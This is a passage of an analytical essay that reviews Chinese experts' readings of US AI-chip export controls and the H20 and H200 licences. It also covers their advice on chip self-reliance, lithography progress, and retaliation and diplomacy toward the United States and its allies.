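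Two other assessments from the second half of that month are similarly bleak. In one, described by Duchâtel and colleagues, Renmin University's International Monetary Institute found that export controls had become a tool for suppressing competitors and consolidating American technological hegemony. In the other, a writer for a Shenzhen industry association, under the pen name Fei Junzi, described a "dual blockade" of supply cutoffs and legal threats. Washington had stopped H20 sales in April and was restricting chip design software as Fei wrote, so it was natural to expect further restrictions.

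### How the forecast fared

Taken literally, CICIR's forecast proved wrong within two months. In July the Commerce Department withdrew its new restrictions on design software, and the H20 returned. The H200 decision followed in December. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. An agency that disliked the president's decision could have delayed them instead. Wang and Delach say the State Department did hold up the process in early 2026 by pushing for tighter rules.

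The forecast can be read more generously, because the Chinese text says that the strength (力度) of the controls will only grow, and overall strength might grow even as one chip becomes available. Washington did tighten other controls. It restricted equipment for foreign-owned chip factories in China in August 2025, later acted against sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, and restricted remote access in November 2026. CCPIT's *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026), from China's official trade promotion council, reports that Chinese experts called the action on subsidiaries "targeted and discriminatory". By "targeted" they evidently meant aimed at China, whereas American officials use the word to mean narrow.

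But nobody has a way to measure the combined effect of these changes. A Chinese AI company that is short of processors might accept three new restrictions in exchange for an H200 licence. CICIR did not say how it would measure the overall strength of the controls, and its forecast, read generously, is hard to disprove mainly because of that vagueness.

Li Yan, who heads the CICIR institute, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on controls getting tighter. In a *Global Times* column of late May 2025, she traced American policy to the financial crisis of the late 2000s, after which Americans blamed globalisation, and increasingly China, for lost factories and trade deficits. As long as that view persists, she argued, it matters little who is president. Biden justified the technology war on national security grounds and worked through allies, while Trump talks about American advantage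 and prefers bilateral deals and winning world markets. In her view, both approaches lead to American dominance of the global technology ecosystem, with as little room as possible for China.

The H20's return did not change her mind. In September 2025 she called the competition a "long-term, high-pressure strategic game" about which China "cannot harbor any illusions", as Duchâtel and colleagues quote her. This is consistent with her column, because if the contest is over whose ecosystem the world uses, selling American chips to Chinese companies can be one way to win it.

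### Why the H20 came back

Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics gave four reasons for the H20's return, according to a summary by Duchâtel and colleagues. Zhang argued that the military case for the ban had turned out to be weak, that Huawei's Ascend 910C now outperformed the H20, and that the ban was hurting Nvidia badly. The fourth reason was that H20 sales would not threaten the lead of American companies such as Oracle and Google, which had already installed large numbers of Nvidia's far more advanced GB200.

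A government trying to contain China could have lifted the ban for any of the last three reasons. For example, if Chinese companies can buy something better at home, banning the H20 costs Nvidia money without holding those companies back. But if officials lifted the ban because the military case for it had collapsed, that case must have been part of why they imposed it, as Washington had said all along.

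The four reasons explain the timing less well. The PLA's habits, for example, had surely not changed in the three months between the ban and its reversal. The trade talks fit the dates better. When Washington lifted its ban on design software in July, China agreed to speed up shipments of rare earths that it had held back. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, the United States has used its controls to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade, as well as for security. Washington may still want to hold China back, but it has evidently been willing to relax some controls in exchange for minerals or a share of Nvidia's sales.

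Several Chinese commentators also emphasised the harm to the United States. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Washington reportedly conditionally eases Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) attributed the easing to the damage American companies had suffered from losing the Chinese market. In a *Global Times* round table in February 2026, Liu Weidong of CASS's Institute of American Studies discussed the "silicon curtain", a term commentators had started to use by analogy with the Iron Curtain. Liu thought the comparison only partly right. The Soviet and American blocs had little trade to lose, but Washington had tried decoupling and quickly found it unrealistic and harmful to itself. Liu argued that its curtain was therefore selective and hesitant. Liu still thought the United States was trying to hold up Chinese progress in AI, so on this account the loosening reflects the limits of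 American power and is not evidence that its aim has changed.

The most detailed analysis of the H200 licences is *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. It followed Trump's visit to Beijing in May, during which Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The center describes a shift from blanket restriction to "selective, conditional approval". It sees the licences as a compromise rather than a softening, because it believes Washington is equally reluctant to give up the Chinese market and to let China have a stable supply of computing power.

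This gives commercial motives much more weight than CICIR did, and it matches what American officials were saying. Trump first told reporters that the chips hadn't come up in the talks, then said that they had and that "something could happen on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio accepted the sales but thought it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Like Sullivan, Rubio wanted the US to stay ahead, which is a much more limited aim than stopping China's rise. The Fudan analysis, however, treats keeping dominance and preventing China from catching up as parts of the same logic.

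### Selling chips to keep customers

Wang Ning, of a research institute under China's Ministry of Commerce, gave an explanation in May 2025 that fits the later sales better than CICIR's forecast does. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, Wang thought Washington was moving from denying China technology to undermining the market for Chinese chips. Dropping the diffusion rule let American companies sell more abroad, which would preserve their global lead with less harm to them.

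The same reasoning applies inside China. When a company buys Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses a sale, and the company's engineers keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, each of which makes switching more expensive. Wang and Delach report that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, both defended the H200 sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American software. Chinese analysts who suspect this motive can therefore cite both men's open support for it.

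The terms of the sales are harder to reconcile with Wang's explanation. If Washington wanted to deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers, it would sell as many chips as possible at low prices. Instead it capped the H200's volume, gave American buyers priority and took a quarter of the revenue, all of which helps Huawei. Chinese AI developers with H200s can also train better models than they could without them. So if Wang is right, Washington is trying to hold back China's chip industry in a way that helps its AI industry.

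SHIO's *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China’s technological self-reliance* (2026), from Shanghai's government information office, cites unnamed analysts who thought Washington allowed the sales because it wanted to contain Chinese AI without forcing China into a technological leap. On this reading, allowing some sales is part of the containment strategy.

In 2023 Li Zheng argued that chips were not the core of American competition with China. At the February round table, by then deputy director of CICIR's Institute of American Studies, he discussed Pax Silica, an American initiative of December 2025 that brings partner countries together to secure supply chains from minerals to data centres. He said American policy had moved from Biden's small yard, a "restriction paradigm" for blocking the opponent, to Trump's "competition paradigm", which reshapes the whole ecosystem. In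 his view, export controls were still the foundation, but Washington had turned them into "policy building blocks" (政策积木) that it could assemble, rearrange or take apart at will.

Describing the controls as blocks that Washington can add or remove fits 2025 and 2026 much better than "only tighten, never loosen". The suspended 50 percent rule is one such block. But if Washington can add and remove blocks without changing its purpose, no single licence or restriction is strong evidence of what that purpose is. Li Zheng still called it containment (遏压).

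Scholars at Shanghai universities describe a similar shift. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*, a March 2026 paper from the Fudan center, describes a "dual-track approach" in which Washington reviews chip exports more strictly while helping American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. Lu and Cai's *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), a paper from Tongji University, lists increasingly systematic sanctions among the features of Trump's policy.

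Cai Cuihong, the Fudan professor who had compared American policy to warfare, discussed that policy again in an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai said that Trump's reversal of some Biden-era policies "in no sense represents a relaxation" of technology competition with China. But those policies were executive orders on AI, and Cai's history of three administrations does not discuss the H200 licences, the most obvious evidence of relaxation. Elsewhere in the interview, Cai describes Trump's second term as more transactional than Biden's, which is consistent with granting the licences, and says the Commerce Department must weigh the danger of strengthening Chinese AI against the danger of losing markets and speeding up China's search for substitutes.

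### Beijing's own restrictions

Chinese officials mostly tried to keep companies from buying the American chips, which suggests they did not see the sales as a simple concession. On 31 July 2025, soon after the H20 returned, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. In September the market regulator moved forward with an antitrust case against Nvidia, and the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In November, according to Duchâtel and colleagues, the government began to require domestic AI chips in state-funded data centres, and projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

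Shen Yi, the Fudan professor who had described US policy as containment before the first chip rules, supported the summons on the day it happened. He wrote that an internet company that depends on foreigners for its core components is building a house on someone else's foundation. The immediate worry was that Nvidia's chips might contain hidden controls that would let the United States track them or shut them down, which Nvidia denied. BIS makes a similar argument about military buyers. Each government says it cannot check what it most needs to know, so it restricts a whole class of sales.

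Shen's conclusion doesn't depend on a backdoor, because Washington had already cut off the H20 once without touching the hardware. Wang and Delach cite a December 2025 commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, which argued that a temporary loosening could not restore trust after such erratic policy. They also found objections that imports might take sales from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed customers, and that CUDA would tie developers to Nvidia. The Fudan analysis of May 2026 adds that chips that had passed through the United States for testing might arrive tampered with, and that paying Washington a share of the price would mean accepting its authority over the supply chain.

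Not everyone wanted to refuse. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told the *Global Times* that a reasonable flow of high-end computing power would help AI applications, as Ni and Wen (2026), in *美政府"放行"后,外媒议论英伟达H200在华销售前景*, report. This is a notable thing to hear from a representative of Nvidia's Chinese competitors. A *People's Daily* interview of July 2025 also conceded that the available Nvidia chip could not train the very largest models. (Wang and Delach say it was about the H200, but the chip on offer to China that month was the H20.)

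Beijing eventually chose to ration Nvidia's H200 chips. Wang and Delach write that it authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in early 2026, but that those companies had yet to place orders. In July, The Straits Times reported in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) on a scheme under which companies would apply for a specific number of chips and say why they needed them. The total might stay below 200,000, less than a quarter of what the United States had licensed by the end of May. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while continuing towards self-sufficiency.

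The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's US allowance, by then up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. That suggests Beijing objected less to Chinese companies using Nvidia's chips than to having them in domestic data centres, where they would compete with Huawei's chips and a shutdown would do the most damage.

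In May, Trump had said that China was not buying H200s because "they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own. The Fudan analysis objected that this confused cause and effect, because American conditions had put buyers off. Both governments were clearly responsible, but Beijing's rationing of the H200 is hard to blame entirely on Washington, which had already licensed the chip. The Fudan argument fits Blackwell chips better, because there the American restriction comes first.

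China's caution shows that officials were treating imported chips as a source of dependence. They would have had reason to do so whether Washington was pursuing containment, raising money or unable to decide on a policy, so their caution does not prove the analysts right about American motives.

### What could have changed the diagnosis

Li Yan came closest to naming an exception. In her May 2025 column, she said that technological containment would remain central to American strategy unless something unexpected intervened, such as a technological leap or a major geopolitical conflict. Such events might change American policy, but she did not say what would show that she had misread it. Since she treats restricting chips and capturing markets as two ways to the same end, neither a ban nor a sale would count as evidence against her reading.

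The argument in a July 2026 CASS paper, *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* ("China–US strategic stalemate in the Trump 2.0 period and China's strategic planning"), is even harder to contradict. Wang and Jiang (2026) admit that the Trump administration has never formally set out a China strategy, but they reconstruct one with three parts: overhauling the American state, reshaping the international order and managing competition with China. Managing competition, they say, doesn't mean competing less. In their view, because so much of the strategy takes place in the United States or in third countries, its true purpose is better hidden and China is less likely to overreact. They treat exports of chips and other digital products as part of a race for position in the world's digital infrastructure.

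Almost no American behaviour, friendly or hostile, could count against Wang and Jiang's account of what Washington wants. Many observers think that Trump has sidelined officials such as Rubio, who used to demand a much harder line on China. Wang and Jiang suggest that these hawks may be quiet because they are already getting what they want by indirect means. They add in a footnote that their framework would still hold even if Washington published a formal China strategy. They are, however, quite open-minded about whether relations will improve, and list trade, American public opinion and China's growing strength among the factors that might steady the relationship.

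The problem also appears between analysts, who attribute opposite aims to Washington. The analysts cited by the Shanghai information office thought Washington was selling chips to avoid driving China towards self-sufficiency. Sinification's *September 2025 Digest* (2025), a round-up of Chinese commentary, summarises an argument by Li Wei that the United States is deliberately pushing China towards self-sufficiency. Either may be right, but if both selling chips and refusing to sell them can serve a hostile purpose, neither is evidence of hostile intent.

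Sales of chipmaking tools would test the theory of Li Yan and Wang Ning better than sales of chips. Washington might sell H200s to keep China dependent, but it could hardly sell advanced lithography machines for that reason, because Chinese factories would use them to replace American chips. Allowing such sales would be strong evidence against the theory. So far Washington hasn't allowed them. It tightened equipment rules in August 2025, and in 2026 a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. One would expect a country to sell chips but withhold the tools for making them if it wanted to keep its customers, but also if it had military worries, since it can stop selling chips in a crisis but cannot take back a factory.

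The one partial exception is design software, which helps Chinese engineers develop rivals to Nvidia's chips. Washington allowed its sale to China again after a few weeks, but did so to restart rare earth shipments.

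## Advice on building up China's own chip industry

Chinese analysts disagree about what the US wants, but most think China should make its own chips. Self-reliance is already official policy, so recommending it is safe for an author but gives officials little to act on. The useful disagreements are about which chips to build first, which technology to invest in and how much the state should direct the work.

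### Mature chips or advanced ones

An early 2023 essay translated by CSIS blames China's weakness on its companies' habit of dealing with foreigners instead of one another. China had a firm at almost every stage of chipmaking. But when AMEC built the country's first machines for etching circuits into silicon, mainland factories would not buy them, so AMEC had to sell to Taiwanese companies first. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, sent its orders to TSMC. Washington could therefore cut off a leading Chinese company knowing that no domestic partner was ready to replace the foreign one.

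The essay's author wants China to build a complete production line at 28 nanometres, first without American equipment and then without any foreign equipment or materials that could be withheld. China would then do the same at 14 nanometres. The author defends starting with chips less advanced than the 7-nanometre ones Huawei was already using, arguing that being able to improve one's own tools matters more than the best chip one can make today, and that most car chips are 28 nanometres or older.

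The first stage relied on Japanese and European equipment, so it soon became harder, as Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls in 2023. The author's comparison of old and new processes is also misleading, because it measures capacity rather than value. Processes below 10 nanometres made up only 2 percent of world capacity in 2021, against nearly 61 percent for 28 nanometres and older, but the essay also reports that advanced chips earned half of TSMC's revenue that year.

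In *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* (2025), He Pengyu, a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University, argues that China should "walk on two legs" (两条腿走路) by securing an advantage in mature chips while continuing to work on advanced ones. Industries such as cars, consumer electronics and machinery use about 70 percent of the world's chips, mostly mature ones. He calls mature chips a potential 根据地 (*gēnjùdì*), the Communist Party's old word for the rural bases from which it fought its way to power.

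The historical model is Japan's pocket calculator industry. In the 1960s and 1970s, American chipmakers concentrated on mainframe computers and paid little attention to low-priced calculators. Japanese calculator companies turned to domestic suppliers and pressed them constantly on price and delivery. Those suppliers adopted CMOS, a low-power way of building circuits that most American firms considered risky. When Japanese companies began making memory chips on a large scale, CMOS and efficient factories let them undersell the Americans. By the mid-1980s, nearly all the American firms had left the memory business.

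Chinese factories can learn through volume production, but one that becomes excellent at making 40-nanometre car chips still cannot buy an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Mature production can help with advanced chips mainly by giving Chinese toolmakers customers and practice.

He Pengyu's evidence on toolmakers is stronger. Chinese suppliers of equipment, materials and design software used to have 10 percent or less of their home market, partly because replacing a foreign machine on a working line is risky. When factories expanded after the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021, they bought more from domestic suppliers for their new lines. Revenue at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, grew by about 50 percent a year. Chinese machines made up roughly 35 percent of the tools installed at factories in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of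 equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

He Pengyu also advises officials not to cap the expansion, arguing that competition should set the limit, but in the same passage urges the state to make market dominance a strategic goal and support it firmly. That support could weaken the limit set by competition, because a company with state backing can keep building long after its sales stop justifying it.

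Shi, Hong and Liu (2024), of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, put more emphasis on advanced chips in *The Impact of the U.S. CHIPS and Science Act of 2022*. They want the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's main investor in chip companies, to provide long-term support for research, particularly on high-end chips. They also want China to train and recruit more people, citing an industry forecast of a shortage of 300,000 by 2025.

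Which advice is better depends on what China fears most. Starting with making mature chips at home would fairly soon protect its carmakers from a cutoff, but would help AI, the main target of the American rules, only after a long delay.

### Technical ways round the limits

China cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns, so some analysts look for ways to get more computing power from chips made on older ones. In an introduction to the English translation of He Pengyu's essay, Kyle Chan of Princeton University lists chiplets and 3D packaging among the methods China is trying.

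Chiplets are small chips that are made separately and joined in one package to work like a single large processor. Their main advantage is that a defect ruins less silicon. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is about e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 20 percent of 8-square-centimetre processors will be good (e^−1.6), compared with about 67 percent of 2-square-centimetre chiplets (e^−0.4). The manufacturer can test the chiplets and assemble only the good ones, so the same silicon yields more than three times as many working processors, before any losses in assembly. This is especially useful to a company like SMIC, which prints each fine pattern in several exposures and so has more chances for error.

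In 3D packaging, the manufacturer stacks chips and connects them vertically, as in high-bandwidth memory.

Neither technique makes the transistors smaller. If a newer process fits three times as many transistors into the same area, a company using the older one needs about three times as much silicon to match it. Older transistors also use more electricity for each calculation, and stacked chips are hard to cool. A data-centre operator with cheap power can tolerate much of this, but a phone maker can't.

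China starts from a fairly strong position in chip packaging. Han and Xiong count assembly, testing and packaging among its competitive advantages, and Shi and colleagues put its share of the world packaging and testing market at 57 percent, including 19 percentage points for Taiwan. But most packaging is much simpler than joining an AI processor to high-bandwidth memory, and China can no longer import the better grades of that memory.

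Yang and colleagues, who include two CASS economists, recommend paying more attention to unconventional technical routes (非传统技术路线). Scientists have suggested several. Chu Junhao, a semiconductor specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told CGTN (2024) that China should explore new kinds of devices. He asked whether it could make breakthroughs in compute-in-memory, which does calculations where the data is stored, and in spintronics, which uses the magnetism of electrons as well as their charge. *Acquiring commanding heights of "gallium system" semiconductor technology* (Zhang, 2023) favours gallium-based semiconductors as a route to a first breakthrough in optoelectronics. Gallium compounds are good for lasers and power electronics, but they are no substitute for silicon in AI processors.

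At least one unconventional approach to chipmaking has reached a pilot line. *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026) describes a start-up that works with two-dimensional semiconductors, materials as thin as a single layer of atoms or molecules. The company hopes to match 5-nanometre chips by 2029 without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, but pilot lines often fail to become factories.

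These routes are attractive because Washington cannot withhold a technology that nobody has yet. The essay from early 2023 contains a good objection. China's carmakers overtook foreign rivals by switching to electric cars, but they had first spent years developing their own vehicles, and only companies with their own products were willing to try the new technology. Most new kinds of chip would also need many of the machines that China now has trouble buying.

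Yang and colleagues also advise closer ties with countries outside the main chip powers. These countries are less likely to have joined the American controls, but also less likely to have what China needs, because the hardest machines to replace come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Who should direct the work

Third, Yang and colleagues propose a shared research institution modelled on imec, a Belgian centre where competing companies jointly fund research and then develop their own products. This might reduce duplication, since several Chinese companies are trying to solve the same problems separately. But imec can test ideas on the newest machines because their makers, including ASML, are among its partners. A Chinese version would have to start with older or domestic machines.

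The 2023 essay is more skeptical of research institutes. It says that universities and institutes carried out most of the state's big chip projects and aimed at technical targets that foreigners had already reached, while Chinese factories kept buying foreign equipment. It argues that companies should do the work and be judged by whether they can make competitive products in large quantities.

The same author also wants a powerful central authority over these companies, modelled on the Central Special Committee, which ran China's atomic bomb, missile and nuclear submarine programmes and answered directly to the top leadership. The new committee would require production lines to use domestic equipment and toolmakers to meet the needs of those lines, and would provide money only for these purposes. The author admits that chips are a more complicated task than weapons. A weapons programme has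 one customer, who hardly cares about the price, while a chip factory has to make the same thing millions of times at a price that buyers will accept. Forcing factories to try Chinese machines also would not make those machines reliable.

Lithography already has some central direction. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), experts at the level of the State Council reportedly guided the 28-nanometre programme. That is much less direction than a committee answering to the Party leadership would provide, and it does not show that the essay had any influence.

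Zhu Jing (2022), responding to the CHIPS Act, recommended a new ten-year plan for the industry and a longer one to 2035. Zhu wanted the state to organise work on lithography and other chokepoints, reward leading engineers according to their contributions, and speed up the testing of domestic equipment on large production lines. For new technologies, Zhu preferred competition through "horse races", in which several teams pursue the same goal, and the "unveiling" system, in which the government publishes a problem for whichever team can solve it. This division seems sensible because engineers know roughly what a lithography machine has to do, but nobody knows which new device will work.

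Zhu's urgency came partly from a calculation that the CHIPS Act would give the United States 30 to 40 percent of the world's advanced capacity within five years. The act's 25 percent tax credit, worth $24 billion, implied almost $100 billion of investment by companies. Zhu added $37 billion of subsidies and assumed that $2 billion would pay for capacity of 10,000 wafers a month. That gave about 700,000 wafers a month of new capacity, when the world total was 1.22 million. But the subsidies help pay for the same factories, so Zhu probably counted that money twice. Leaving the subsidies out of the calculation lowers the new factories' share of the world's advanced capacity from about 36 percent to 29 percent.

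In *Evolutionary Analysis of Foreign Technology Export Controls and Response Strategies*, He, Li and colleagues (2024), who work at science-policy institutes, advise officials to turn foreign control lists into lists of research tasks. They consider a control list a "mirror" of China's weaknesses and would use changes in it to measure the country's progress. For example, they say that BIS raised a battery threshold from 250 to 350 watt-hours per kilogram because a Chinese company had reached 255.

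Using the American control list to set China's research priorities is a clever idea, but by its proponents' own count the list restricted 2,732 items for China in mid-2023, far too many to serve as priorities. It would also let Washington choose China's research agenda. He Pengyu and the 2023 essay both criticize this "follower model" (跟随模式), in which Chinese projects chase whatever foreigners already have.

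Other advice from these institutes is more practical. He Defang and colleagues want the government to buy domestic products and compensate companies that risk being the first to use a new Chinese machine, which addresses the problem AMEC had. They also propose an early-warning system to assess how each change in foreign controls would affect Chinese industry. Han and Xiong recommend that China check its supply chains for weak points and stockpile whatever it cannot soon make or replace. A stockpile would give China more time, although AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

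Basic research has the widest support, though it is the slowest to produce results. *Strengthen Building of Basic Research Capacity for Semiconductor Research* (Luo and Li, 2023) presents it as a foundation for self-reliance. Scientists on China's national political advisory body made the same case in China Daily in March 2023, a month after Xi Jinping had called for stronger basic research. They may well be right, but since Xi's speech came first, their agreement is weak evidence that they reached this view independently.

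### Whether pressure speeds up innovation

Several of these authors think the controls will do more damage at first than later. Han and Xiong write that the controls are an obstacle in the short term but may create a "reverse incentive" (反向激励) in the long term that speeds up China's move away from American technology. Shi and colleagues expect severe shortages of high-end chips at first but only limited lasting harm, because other suppliers will fill the gap and Chinese companies will innovate faster.

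The controls can help China's chip industry only if they bring Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had, and the suppliers use the extra sales to improve their technology. The gain must also exceed what China loses in foreign machines, chips and scientific contacts. Even then, China's industry will fall further behind as it becomes more independent unless it improves faster than its foreign competitors.

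There is good evidence that American sanctions won customers for Chinese toolmakers. Chinese factories that had ignored domestic tools began to buy them after the sanctions, and the share of Chinese machines is rising quickly. But He Pengyu also gives much of the credit to the global chip shortage and the boom in electric cars, which the controls did not cause, so nobody can say how fast the toolmaker Naura would have grown without the controls.

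It is harder to judge whether sales lead to better technology. Zhu warned in 2022 that replacement was nearing a limit, because Chinese companies had already replaced many of the easy products and the difficult ones remained. Chinese versions of some difficult products, including lithography machines, have since appeared, so the limit was evidently not fixed.

He Defang and colleagues give the best reasons for doubting that the gains exceed the losses. In the research they review, high-tech imports encourage domestic research. Controls reduce those imports but also push companies to do more for themselves, and the paper does not say which effect is larger. He and colleagues fear that the controls could trap China in "low-end lock-in". They also describe a pattern in which foreign governments relax a control as soon as China masters the technology, so that imports take the market before Chinese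 companies can recover their costs. American sales of the H20 fit this pattern fairly well. If so, pressure speeds up innovation only while it lasts, and Washington can remove it before Chinese suppliers have recovered what they spent.

Shi and colleagues support their optimism with an economic model that estimates a short-term loss of 0.09 to 0.71 percentage points of China's 2020 GDP. They considered a complete chip embargo by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and an extreme case in which Taiwan and South Korea joined. The estimated loss is small even though both scenarios are much harsher than the controls in force. However, the model measures the value of what industries buy from one another, and China's official tables did not list chips separately, so the researchers had to estimate their share of broader categories, such as 11 percent of electronic components.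 This method can miss the harm to an AI company that lacks one type of processor and has no substitute for it.

Their long term also has no date attached, so no shortage, however lasting, could prove them wrong.

### Wu Zihao's forecast

Wu Zihao, who writes from the chip industry rather than a think tank, estimated a timeline in an essay that soon disappeared from Chinese platforms. In Zhang and Welch's translation, Wu said Chinese companies would need at least five years to supply the etching, deposition and inspection tools for a 28-nanometre line, even if everything went perfectly. Lithography, the weakest link, would take longer. Wu estimated that with the whole country's resources behind the effort, China would have its first chance to make 28-nanometre chips entirely with its own equipment in 2030.

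Wu expected that by then the rest of the world would be using TSMC's A14, a process many generations newer. Chinese factories could already make 14-nanometre and even 7-nanometre chips with foreign machines, so Wu described an all-domestic 28-nanometre line as going backwards and asked what the point would be. The other 2023 essay proposed the same line as the foundation of the industry. Both positions had merit, because such a line would be useful to a carmaker but of little use to a company training large AI models.

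Chinese lithography has since advanced faster than Wu suggested. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the manufacturer. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) adds that they can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure. A month before the news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had forecast commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s.

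By the end of July, Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, and the programme had entered validation, in which chip factories check that the equipment works reliably in production. SMEE, an older Chinese lithography company under American sanctions, has also made progress. Chinese suppliers provide more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

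"Mass production" overstates China's output of immersion chipmaking machines so far. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, gives a figure of about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, to be shared by SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment". About two-thirds of the tools that factories in China installed in 2025 were still foreign. Chinese suppliers also lag in materials, with less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion lithography needs, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV chipmaking tools*.

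An all-domestic 28-nanometre line by 2030 therefore looks achievable, and it could come a year or two earlier if validation goes well. Wu gave 2030 as the best case, which was probably a little too pessimistic. Wu's point about the gap with the leading companies has held up better. Immersion machines can make 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures, but each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last, and James puts the first viable Chinese machine capable of this in 2038.

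Chinese chipmakers would go backwards, as Wu feared, only if they had to give up their foreign machines, and most have not had to. ASML still made about 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. For now, a company such as SMIC can keep its Dutch machines for advanced chips and test Chinese ones at 28 nanometres. That could become much harder if Congress passes the MATCH Act and American allies tighten their equipment controls.

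## Advice on retaliation, trade and relations with US allies

Because China will need years to replace foreign chips and machines, analysts have also advised Beijing on how to deal with the United States and its allies in the meantime. Most want China to retaliate somewhat while continuing to trade, but they disagree about how much it can retaliate before it damages that trade.

### The Chinese market as a weapon

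Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, made the boldest case for retaliation. In an interview with the news site Guancha in early 2023, Lu compared American technology to a nuclear weapon that Washington had already used, and said China should respond with its own nuclear weapon, access to the Chinese market. Sinification's *US-China Chip War*, which translates parts of the interview, describes Lu as a long-standing advocate of "independent innovation" who sat on an expert committee on China's plans for a passenger jet.

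American chip companies earn a lot of money in China, and Washington cannot order Chinese customers to keep buying from them. China can therefore threaten to close its market to these companies, but the threat is probably most useful if China never carries it out. A company that China has shut out has nothing left to lose there and less reason to argue China's case in Washington. Closing the market would also partly finish what the US government had started by making its own companies give up Chinese sales.

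In a September 2022 report translated by des Garets Geddes, Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan advised Beijing to keep opening the economy so that the Chinese market, and American companies' profits in it, could serve as leverage and "when necessary, a strategic weapon". American companies that earn more in China have more reason to oppose new controls at home.

This leverage did not prevent the 2022 rules, but it may have had more effect under Trump. Nvidia's chief executive met the president on 10 July 2025, and four days later the company confirmed that the government was preparing to license the H20.

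Shen and Mo also thought that the Chinese market would limit how far American allies followed Washington. They pointed out that China was South Korea's largest semiconductor market, and that Japan had refused an American request to stop Nikon from selling deep-ultraviolet lithography machines to China. By the end of January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to controls of their own. Shen and Mo were still partly right, because they had predicted limited cooperation rather than none, and ASML still sells older machines to China.

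That agreement prompted the February 2023 column by the industry analyst Gu Wenjun that Zhang and Welch translated. Some Japanese politicians were predicting that China would "100%" retaliate, which Gu considered a trap. He accepted that some retaliation was essential, but argued that cutting ties in anger would help the United States strengthen its alliances and isolate China.

Gu wanted China to treat foreign companies according to how they behaved. Friendly companies that brought better technology than China already had could receive subsidies, provided they did a certain share of their manufacturing with Chinese content. Hostile companies should face punishment, but according to law and international norms. He also wrote that Western equipment makers were merely obeying their governments, which makes them harder to classify. If a Dutch company stops shipping machines because Dutch law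 requires it to, punishing the company will not change the law. Gu did not explain how officials should distinguish hostile companies from those that were only obeying their governments.

### Courting allies and managing competition

Gu Xueming and Liu Yiming, the economists who analysed American policy in terms of "technology power", give more attention to diplomacy. In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, they argue that the more others try to blockade China, the more important it is for China not to isolate itself. But they warn that making concessions in exchange for cooperation would put China in the weaker position in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

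They therefore recommend that China accept heavy political losses to show Washington its resolve, while looking for ways to resume the two governments' strategic and economic dialogue. The governments would use those talks to try to agree on which kinds of industrial subsidy are acceptable. The plan requires American officials to see China's willingness to accept losses as determination rather than aggression, and the paper does not suggest which actions they would interpret that way.

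The paper proposes that China work with Europe on the digital economy, green industry and cybersecurity, and offer Japan and South Korea a supply-chain initiative that also includes Southeast Asia. It also proposes that China form an "anti-intervention alliance" with developing countries and examine with them whether economic and technological sanctions comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

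These may be good ideas, but few of them have much to do with chipmaking. When the Dutch government decides whether ASML can sell a machine to China, it has to weigh Washington's displeasure against the benefits of cooperating with Beijing in areas such as green industry, and Washington has much more leverage over it than Beijing does.

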